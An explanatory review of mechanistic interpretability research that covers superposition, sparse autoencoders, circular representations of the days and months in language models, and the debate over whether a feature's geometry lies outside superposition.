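# Whether neural network features are directions, subspaces, manifolds or computational variables

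## Features as directions: the picture in place by 2023

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by breaking the network into parts that a person can understand. Training produces millions or billions of unlabeled numerical weights, so researchers must first decide what the parts are. They call these parts features. By 2023, most of the field thought of a feature as a direction, but since 2024 researchers have disagreed about what a feature is.

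The single neuron is the obvious candidate for a part, and some neurons in image classifiers do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's head. Such neurons are rare in language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The main alternative is that every neuron in a layer takes part in encoding many concepts, so one has to study the layer as a whole, using geometry. *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a set of lecture notes by Bau (2024), traces this view to work by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart in the 1980s.

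### Points, lines, planes and curves

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A list of three numbers would specify a point in three-dimensional space. Pythia-70M, a small open language model, has 512 numbers at each layer, so at any given layer, each input corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space.

A direction is a line through the origin, where every number is zero, like a taut string through the centre of the room. A perpendicular from the point to this line meets it at some distance from the origin. In the picture of 2023, that distance measures the strength of a concept.

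A subspace is a flat region through the origin that several directions span. For example, two directions that don't lie on the same line span a plane.

A manifold, in this literature, is a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the activation vectors for a concept appear to lie. A ring, for example, is one-dimensional because a point on it can move only forwards or backwards, but no straight line contains it. The smallest subspace containing a ring centred on the origin is a plane. The months can therefore both occupy a plane and lie on a circle, but the circle is the more specific description because it also implies that most of the plane is empty.

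### The hypothesis of 2022

The paper that fixed the vocabulary is by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. It splits its claim about networks into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe a network's activations in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. Linearity means that each feature has a direction. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation vector is

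x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

This is the linear representation hypothesis in its 2022 form. It allows features to be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. For example, no linear function of the pixels can determine whether a photograph contains a dog. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, has to be a weighted sum. The paper adds that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, a point that has since caused considerable difficulty.

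Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include a mixture of cat and car. The second, any property humans understand, excludes properties that a network might learn but humans have not discovered. They loosely adopted the third, a property that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network. They conceded that this was slightly circular and warned against fixing a definition too early.

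"Toy Models of Superposition" argued for linearity partly on engineering grounds. Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Directions may also help a network generalise beyond examples close to those it has seen. A network could instead pack two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 into a single number, t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, by rounding x down to one of Z levels and using y to fill the gap between levels. But later layers would have to unpack t before using it, and the sharp jumps in the rounding are probably hard to learn by gradient descent. The paper judged such codes unlikely to be widespread, though it presented this as an intuition about efficiency.

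### Five features in two dimensions

An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to need many more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions that are only nearly perpendicular, even though this causes some interference between features. This allows for many more than n features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

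To see whether a network would do this, Elhage and colleagues built one small enough to inspect. The input x is a list of n made-up features, each of which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix transposed expands it again:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, so anyone can read the learned directions from W.

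With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network keeps the two most important features at right angles and discards the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it keeps all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The reading of one unit-length vector along another is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. So when one feature is fully present and the others are absent, each of its two neighbours still reads 0.31. The other two features, at 144 degrees, read −0.81. The arithmetic for all five, before the offset and the ReLU, is as follows.

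| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Reading when only feature 1 is present | Reading when features 1 and 3 are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When feature 1 is present alone, the false readings are easy to remove. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero without affecting the true reading, and a small negative offset pushes the readings of 0.31 towards or below zero. The offset also lowers the true reading, so the trained network compensates with slightly longer vectors. When features 1 and 3 are both present, their sum points exactly along direction 2, so the network cannot distinguish the pair from a moderately strong feature 2 alone.

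Sparsity determines how often two or more features are present at once, which is the case the network cannot handle. If each of five independent features is present a tenth of the time, two or more coincide on about 8 per cent of inputs, so the network gains three extra features and makes only occasional errors. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide on 81 per cent of inputs, and the network would be wrong most of the time. A network without the ReLU does not benefit from representing the extra features at any sparsity, because it cannot discard the false readings.

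The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a network also has to recover the features it packs into them. Elhage and colleagues estimated that, at a fixed sparsity, the number of usable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though the proportion rises as features become rarer. Their estimate uses a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

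Training the toy model tends to put features that never occur together at opposite ends of a line, and features that always occur together at right angles or, where there is no room for that, side by side. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that some of the neater polygons and polyhedra may be peculiar to the toy model, and says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still uses the model, and compares the effective number of features the network represents with its m dimensions. Up to m, the directions can stay orthogonal. Between m and n, the total number of features, the directions must overlap while some features still go unrepresented. At n, every feature is represented.

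When the pentagon's five features are independent and equally important, their order around the ring is arbitrary, because swapping any two leaves the loss unchanged. The ring is a by-product of packing five features into two dimensions.

Superposition is one explanation of why the vectors for unrelated concepts are not orthogonal. Bau presents it alongside a rival explanation from Park, Choe and Veitch, who represent a concept as the difference between the vectors for paired words that differ in one respect, such as "man" and "woman". They argue that concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal if angles are measured with an inner product corrected for the covariance of the model's output vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note the objection that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in a space with so many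 dimensions, which somewhat weakens this result. Both explanations treat a concept as a direction.

### Running the model backwards

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set, it should be possible to recover the set from the vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, first tested the method on synthetic data built from known directions and recovered those directions almost exactly. Their early attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Two larger efforts followed in 2023.

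Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, state the assumption openly. Each activation vector x is a sum of unknown vectors gⱼ with weights aⱼ, and most of the weights are zero. The autoencoder looks for the gⱼ in two steps:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

The first step turns the activation vector into a list of coefficients c, none of them negative. The second rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the rows of M, each multiplied by its coefficient. Those rows are the dictionary, and one row is an atom. The dictionary holds more atoms than the activation vector has numbers, twice as many in one of the paper's main runs. Training minimises

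‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by α, which encourages the autoencoder to reconstruct each vector from few atoms. Each atom has a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the second term by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients, without using fewer atoms.

To judge the results, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each atom from text that activated it, then predict from the description alone how strongly the atom would respond to other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Atoms scored much higher than individual neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions in early layers, but the advantage had almost vanished by the last layer. Scores also varied between atoms. Among the first five in one dictionary,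 the atom for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. In a more telling test, the researchers took sentences where the model must work out who received a gift and swapped in coefficients from a sentence with a different recipient. They needed to change fewer atoms than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to bring the output equally close to the new answer.

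That same autumn, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a single-layer transformer. Anthropic's summary of the work reports that 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. In practice, many researchers now used "feature" to mean an atom of a learned dictionary.

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of vectors whatever shape the activations have, so getting such a list is not evidence that the network is built from directions. The training loss depends on how the vectors are arranged relative to one another only insofar as this affects reconstruction and sparsity, so researchers have to look for any pattern among them afterwards.

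### Why directions were persuasive

The oldest evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as though adding a fixed vector could change the gender of any word. The result is famous, but it does not hold reliably across analogies. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, scored 75 per cent on one set of analogies and below 30 per cent on a larger, more varied set.

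Linear probes are a second source of evidence. A linear probe is trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector. If it succeeds on new inputs, there is a direction along which the property can be read. Researchers have used probes to find directions for properties such as the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places.

The best-known probing result at first looked like a clear counterexample to the idea that features are directions. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, without ever being shown a board. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues found that a probe with a hidden layer could recover whether each square was empty, black or white. When they edited the activations to encode a different position, the network produced moves that were legal in that position, which showed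 that it used its representation of the board. But linear probes recovered the board poorly, with an accuracy of 62 to 75 per cent by the survey's figures.

Chris Olah, who also co-wrote the toy-models paper, predicted that the network was representing the board linearly in terms of other features. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, independently had the same idea, tested it, and described the result in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. The network plays both sides in turn, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine" against "theirs" reached 99 per cent accuracy. Linear probes for black and white had failed because a black disc is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, so no fixed direction sorts discs by colour. Nanda also moved activation vectors along the probes' directions, and the network played legal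 moves for the altered board.

Nanda took this as a hypothesis surviving a test it could well have failed. That is fair, since the prediction went against the evidence of the time. But the hypothesis survived through a change in which features were tested. If researchers can respond to every failure of linearity by looking for better features, no failure can count against the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues make this complaint about much of the later literature. In the Othello case, the jump in accuracy and the successful edits justified the new features.

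The third kind of evidence came from steering, which involves adding a vector to the activations during a run and observing how the output changes. In 2023 Turner and colleagues used steering to turn negative text positive and to make toxic text milder in several language models. Steering gives evidence about whether a network uses a direction. A probe alone cannot establish this, because activations can contain information that has no effect on later computation. Steering has held up better as a demonstration than as a tool, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it "often brittle and unreliable".

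Together, these results were reasonable evidence that networks have many useful directions, but much weaker evidence that all their features are directions. The 2022 paper had claimed only that linearity was widespread. Most of the tests also had only two possible answers, such as male or female, or mine or theirs. A concept represented on a circle can pass such a test, because a straight line can separate any arc of the circle from the rest. If the twelve months lay on a circle, a linear probe could pick out each month, but its score wouldn't show that they were arranged that way.

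### A concept on a circle

Signs of curvature appeared early. The toy-models paper has an appendix on features as multidimensional manifolds. In 2023 Yedidia found that the vectors GPT-2 learns for a word's position in the text form a helix, a result cited in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Researchers then found circles for ordinary concepts such as the days of the week. Unlike the ring in the toy model, these circles had a meaningful order, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday.

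Such a circle can be interpreted in three ways. It may be a new kind of feature that needs two dimensions and can't be split into two separate features. This reading keeps the 2022 account of activations as sums of features but allows some features to have more than one dimension, a change that later papers included in the definition of linearity. The circle may instead be an arrangement of seven ordinary features, one direction for each day. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the positions of such features carry information that superposition does not explain. Or "feature" may be the wrong unit, and researchers should look for a variable, the day of the week, with seven values that the network encodes in some way. Olah had already written about variables in a 2022 essay. It remains to be settled which reading is right and whether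 any experiment could distinguish them.

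## Circles for days and months, and a test for multidimensional features (May 2024)

Researchers first worked out what a circle does inside a network by studying models much smaller than language models, trained only on modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to add modulo 53, with a learned vector of 256 entries for each number. At first, the network quickly fitted its training examples but failed on new ones, and a plot of the vectors along their main principal components showed no pattern. By the time the network answered new problems perfectly, the vectors had formed a circle.

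### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed how a network can calculate with such a circle. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs of numbers modulo 113, then reconstructed its method from its weights and activations. The network turns each number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. To add a and b, the network computes

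cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the point at the combined angle. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

On a single circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the next-best answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, so a wrong answer that comes close on one circle scores lower on the others. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies.

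This is all consistent with the view that features are directions. One direction in the activations carries cos(w(a + b)), another carries sin(w(a + b)), and the output weights read both linearly. One can describe the circle as two one-dimensional features or as one two-dimensional feature, and the 2022 definition allows either description.

A circle also doesn't show which algorithm a network runs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two methods that start from the same circle. The "Clock" method adds angles as described above, which requires multiplying the inputs together. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. Networks with their attention held constant tended to use the "Pizza" method instead. They take the midpoint between the two numbers' points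 on the circle and work out the answer from which line through the centre it falls on. This fails for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

A plot of the number vectors alone can't show whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza method, but the two methods predict different scores. The Pizza scores contain an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle in turn in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

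An analysis can also miss a circular feature. Networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the analysis. It finds that the representation becomes sparse again when the numbers are relabeled by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

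### When a feature needs more than one dimension

These networks had learned only arithmetic. In May 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues, mostly at MIT, released *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (later revised), which looks for similar shapes in models trained on ordinary text. They first needed a criterion for calling a plane a single feature. Finding activation vectors spread over a plane isn't enough, because any two directions span one.

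Engels and colleagues define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to each input in some subset of all inputs. The feature is active on that subset. Over a large body of text, its values form a cloud of points in d dimensions. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the cloud so that its coordinates split into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

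separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

mixture: p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p′(a, b)

The first condition means that a and b are statistically independent. In the second, δ(b) fixes b at zero for a share w of the points, where 0 < w < 1. Those points lie in a lower-dimensional space, and the remaining points, with distribution p′, lie elsewhere. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift satisfies either condition.

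Latitude and longitude are the paper's example of a separable feature. A model might represent both whenever it reads a place name, and the two would then always occur together, filling a two-dimensional region. But if knowing the latitude of a place gives no information about its longitude, p(a, b) factorises and the plane contains two features. (Real places do not quite meet this condition, since land and cities are unevenly spread.)

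A one-hot code is a mixture. Suppose a model gives each breed of dog its own axis, with poodle at (1, 0, 0), beagle at (0, 1, 0) and collie at (0, 0, 1). Only poodles have zeros in both of the last two coordinates, so they split off as a one-dimensional feature. The same step then separates beagles from collies.

Points spread uniformly around a circle meet neither condition. Their coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Rotating the circle leaves the distribution unchanged, so the coordinates are dependent for any choice of axes. The distribution is not a mixture either, because a straight line crosses a circle in at most two points, which have zero probability. A round Gaussian cloud in the same plane would be separable, so the result depends on how the points are distributed in the plane.

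Real data never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each with a measure of degree. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

I is the mutual information between a and b, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero only if they are independent. The minimum is over all rotations. In two dimensions, the researchers try 1,000 angles and estimate the probabilities by counting the points in each cell of a 40-by-40 grid. A low value means that some choice of axes nearly separates the feature into independent parts.

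The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

In two dimensions, v and c define a line, and |v·f + c| is proportional to a point's distance from it. The index is the largest share of points that lie within a narrow band around any one line. The band extends on each side by ε times the points' root-mean-square distance from the line, with ε = 0.1 in the experiments. A high value indicates a mixture. In higher dimensions, the line becomes a flat surface. For a one-hot code with 100 equally common breeds, a surface that contains every breed except one gives an index of 0.99. For an ideal thin ring, the best band lies just inside the rim and holds only about 22 per cent of the points.

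The definition is harder to apply to the days of the week than to either example, because there are only seven values. If the points for each day lay along a spoke from the centre of the circle, a line along Monday's spoke would contain Monday's points and miss the rest, which satisfies the mixture formula. But Engels and colleagues also say the condition means that a and b are never active together, and seven spokes in a plane fail that stricter reading. The index would be low either way, because no single band contains more than a small share of the points. It is therefore clear how the definition applies to a filled ring, but not how it applies to seven separate states arranged in a ring.

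### Searching a dictionary for circles

To find such features without choosing the concepts in advance, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. Two atoms can span the plane of a circle, but the autoencoder would then need both for nearly every point. The sparsity penalty instead favours many atoms that point to different places around the circle, with only a few active for any one point. Neighbouring atoms then point in similar directions, so grouping atoms by cosine similarity should put them together.

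A test on artificial data supported this reasoning. An autoencoder trained on a single circle spread its ten atoms around it. When the data contained two circles in separate planes, clustering the atoms recovered both circles. The atoms' positions were arbitrary, which is a reason to doubt that every atom is a feature of the network.

The search first clusters the atoms. For each cluster, it then takes every activation vector that activates at least one of the cluster's atoms and rebuilds the vector from that cluster's atoms alone, which removes everything else the model was representing. The last step is to project the rebuilt vectors onto pairs of principal components and either look for a shape by eye or compute the two indices.

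Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and examined about half of the clusters. They found three circles, for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked overall intensity, which also determined the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

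They then ranked all 1,000 clusters by a product of the two indices, with the mixture index reversed so that high scores indicated irreducibility. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the indices another way moved the months down to 105th. So the indices give high scores to the circles that people had picked out by eye, but also to dozens of clusters that nobody has interpreted.

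The search found even less in Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Its layer-8 dictionary of 65,536 atoms produced about 2,700 clusters. The researchers inspected about 2,000, found the days and months again, and saw nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. In total, they inspected some 2,500 clusters and found five circles for three calendar concepts. Their paper lists several possible reasons for finding so few. They may have failed to recognise some features, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or few such features may exist. The results don't show which of these reasons apply, and they give little support to the idea that language models commonly represent things as circles.

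### Adding days and months

To find out whether the circles affected the output, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". There were 49 problems for days, from seven days and seven durations, and 144 similar problems for months. They counted an answer as correct if the model ranked it first among the seven days or twelve months.

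| | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing at random | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has all the circles but cannot do the task, so a model can evidently have a circle without being able to use it for addition. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model similar in size to Mistral, is almost perfect on months but much weaker on days. Neither Mistral nor Llama could solve the same problems written as plain modular arithmetic.

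Their mistakes differ too. Of Mistral's 18 errors on days, 13 are the day just before the correct one, as one might expect from a slightly wrong angle. Mistral also fails all seven problems with a duration of seven days, although the answer is the day given in the question. Llama's errors look less geometric, since 11 of the 20 are "Tuesday".

The central experiment moves a day around the circle and observes the answer. At the position of the day's name, the researchers reduce the activation vectors to their top five principal components and train a linear probe to map them onto a circle. Day α, numbered from 0 to 6, has its target at

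(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

If the prompt contains Monday, they set the activation vector's position on the circle to the point for another day, such as Thursday, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts. They need only Thursday's place on the circle, not activations from a prompt about Thursday. They then compare the logits, the model's scores for possible next words, for the original answer and the answer that would be right for Thursday.

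They compared this intervention with three others. The first replaced the whole activation vector with the one from a prompt about the new day, which gives a rough upper limit on the effect. The second replaced only the top five principal components. The third replaced the whole vector with the average, which removes the information about the day. In the early layers of both models, setting the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector with the new day's, and usually better than replacing five components. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final position in the prompt.

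This is strong evidence that the plane carries enough information to determine the answer. But part of the circle's advantage over the five-component intervention may come from how the two interventions treat the rest of the vector. The circular intervention replaces the rest with its average, which removes any backup copy of the original day, while the five-component intervention leaves such copies in place.

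The plane from the autoencoder search also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, using it left the original answer's logit an average of 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained directly on the task. At layer 6, the plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the layer-8 probe had almost no effect. The unsupervised method therefore seems to have found a plane that is more stable across layers than the probe's.

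In a further test, the researchers moved Mistral's representation to points across the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Engels and colleagues conclude that the model treats the circle as a two-dimensional representation, with the day encoded in the angle. However, seven separate directions could produce much the same map, because the plane would also divide into seven wedges if later layers simply picked the day whose direction best matched the point.

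It is less clear how the models do the addition. The top principal components at the final position show no obvious circle for the answer. A clean circle appeared at layer 25 of Mistral once the researchers subtracted everything that the starting day and the duration could explain separately. This is consistent with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Researchers traced such arithmetic circuits more fully only in later work.

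### Between Monday and Tuesday

Most of the evidence so far concerns seven points, one for each day, which are not enough to establish a continuous ring. The case for a single continuous variable would be stronger if positions between the days, such as those between Monday and Tuesday, were also meaningful. Engels and colleagues took activations from layer 30 of Mistral for phrases that combined a day with a time, such as very early, very late, morning or evening. The activations for early times shifted towards the previous day, and those for late times shifted towards the next. In the layer-8 dictionary, the word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

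Later work has weakened the evidence for the time-of-day result. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with 22 clock times for each day. They saw the same shifts, but none exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points by similar amounts. Almost all the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

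They also ran an intervention, which the original test did not include. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push outside the plane, along the difference between early and late, changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

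The space between days could still have encoded uncertainty about which day was meant. When Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that left unclear which of two days was meant, the activation vectors mostly moved inwards along one day's radius rather than into the space between the two days. In excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day, the preceding words shifted all seven days together and hardly rotated them. When the researchers slightly changed activation vectors at layer 2, later layers responded least near the seven days and most between them. They take this as a sign of seven discrete states, but caution that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the regions a model normally uses, and that the scores for the day names account for much of the pattern.

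The best current description of the days of the week is seven states in a circular order. The arcs between them may not be entirely empty, since the web excerpts ended in the names of days and so don't show where "weekend" would fall. Irreducibility as Engels and colleagues measure it does not require continuity, and their interventions on the days remain valid. But if each day occupies a spoke, the week is the case where their mixture formula disagrees with their description of it in words.

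### A sum of subspaces

From the circles, Engels and colleagues drew a revised form of the superposition hypothesis. The older version adds up directions, each multiplied by a single number. The new version replaces each number with a short list fᵢ and each direction with a matrix Vᵢ whose columns span a subspace, so that the activation vector x for an input t is

x(t) = Σ Vᵢ fᵢ(t)

Each fᵢ must be irreducible. As before, there are far more features than dimensions, and only a few are active at once. The subspaces must be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two unit vectors from different subspaces has an absolute value of at most some small δ. If every feature is one-dimensional, the equation reduces to the old one.

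The two versions can describe the same activations. Any point on a circle is a sum of two perpendicular directions, with strengths cos θ and sin θ, so circles do not refute the claim that activation vectors are sums of directions. Engels and colleagues therefore call their hypothesis a stricter version of the 2022 one. It adds a claim about which directions belong together. The two directions of a circle form one unit because they depend on each other and neither occurs alone.

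Using features of more than one dimension may reduce how many features a network can represent. The researchers prove that the number of nearly orthogonal subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the activation space, but in their lower bound the exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension. Their upper bound is much higher. If the lower bound is close to the truth, a network could represent many more features by using as few dimensions as possible for each, which would be consistent with the small number of circles found in the search. The proof assumes that every feature has as many dimensions as the largest one, so a network with a few circles and many single directions would lose much less capacity.

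Engels and colleagues call the evidence for the new hypothesis preliminary. Their definition is statistical, so a feature can be irreducible without affecting anything the model does. They also considered a definition based on interventions, in which a subspace is reducible if one can split it without changing the model's performance on a task. They set this second definition aside because it requires a fixed set of prompts, so it cannot guide an open-ended search.

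Both indices also depend only on where the points lie, not on which day each point represents. A circle that ran Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday would score as well as one in calendar order, so irreducibility cannot explain why the days are in calendar order. Apollo Research's post made this objection the following month.

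## The argument that feature geometry lies outside superposition (June 2024)

In a June 2024 post for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Jake Mendel argued that superposition could not explain the order of the days around their circle. He thought the calendar circles were probably a small part of what superposition could not explain. By "features" he meant the atoms of a sparse autoencoder, assuming that each has a recognisable meaning.

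### Explaining an activation space to someone else

Mendel starts from a test of understanding. Someone who understands an activation space should be able to describe it to another person, in terms they both understand, well enough for that person to build a working equivalent from the description alone. The copy need not have the same values as the original, but a network should be able to use it just as well.

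He then imagines the account that superposition suggests, in which there are 100 million features, each with a short description in words. The activation vector for an input is a weighted sum of the vectors of the features present in that input. These feature vectors can be arranged in any way, provided they are nearly orthogonal.

Real autoencoders fall short of this because the written descriptions rarely predict exactly when or how strongly a feature will be active, and the reconstructions lose information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a test that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million atoms. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Mendel supposes that better methods have solved all these problems and argues that the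 explanation would still fail, because the positions of the vectors carry information that a copy with arbitrary positions would lose.

One could avoid the loss by handing over the decoder matrix, which lists the vector for every atom. Mendel rejects this because the person handing over the matrix does not understand it either. The network's weights would also let someone reproduce the activation space, but nobody accepts a list of weights as an explanation of a network.

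In the comments, Mendel described a case where reconstruction can be perfect. A language model begins by looking up a learned vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder can give each token its own atom if its dictionary has at least as many atoms as the vocabulary has tokens. Each atom then has an obvious label, but the labels only list the vocabulary and omit whatever the model encodes by placing some tokens' vectors near others.

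### Swapping Tuesday and Friday

Mendel finds the days of the week interesting because their vectors lie in order. He would have been less impressed to learn only that the vectors are similar or share a plane.

An idealised week shows what depends on the order. Each day has one atom, the seven vectors have equal length and are evenly spaced around a circle, and only one day is active at a time. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. The cosine between the vectors for two days is 0.62 if the days are one apart, −0.22 if two apart and −0.90 if three apart. Now suppose the vectors for Tuesday and Friday are swapped.

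| Day | Cosine with Monday in calendar order | Cosine with Monday after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Friday | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The list of features is the same as before, and each is active on the same text with the same strength. An autoencoder could reconstruct either arrangement of the days equally well, but rotating Monday by one step now gives Friday.

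Suppose the later layers solve problems such as "two days from Monday" by rotating the starting day 51.4 degrees for each day of the duration. This method solves all 49 of Engels and colleagues' problems when the days are in calendar order, but only 27 when Tuesday and Friday are swapped. In 25 of those 27, neither the starting day nor the correct answer is Tuesday or Friday. The other two start on Tuesday or Friday and have a duration of seven days, so the correct answer is the starting day.

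A network could still learn to work with the swapped week, for instance by storing the next day for each day separately, but it could not find the next day with a single linear map of the plane. The only linear maps that send the corners of a regular heptagon to one another are rotations and reflections. The order therefore determines which computations are simple, and the original later layers would not work with a copy of the activation space that had the wrong order.

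How far this applies to real models depends on whether they rotate anything. The interventions on Mistral and Llama showed that a day's position in the plane affects the answer, but not how the models add. GPT-2 also has the circle but performs at about chance on the problems, so its days must be in order for some other reason. One commenter plotted the atoms from GPT-2's weekday cluster and found that, unlike the idealised atoms, many respond to several days with different strengths. The calendar order was visible in the atoms' vectors but much clearer in the activations that they jointly reconstruct, so some of the circle comes from how the atoms combine.

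### Maps of features and features that split

Besides the calendar example, Mendel cited broader evidence from two-dimensional maps of the atoms. These were made with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when it reduces many dimensions to two. Bricken and colleagues had published such maps, in which atoms with related meanings were grouped together. Mendel argued that if the descriptions of the features captured everything important, a map of their vectors should look like a random mess. Instead, the maps had enough structure that researchers could explore them for hours.

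A map that looks structured is fairly weak evidence by itself, since UMAP can produce apparent clusters from random points. The same problem affects more formal work on geometry. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used random data to obtain results similar to those of an award-winning paper on the subject. The neighbourhoods are more convincing because their atoms have related meanings, and UMAP does not take meanings as input.

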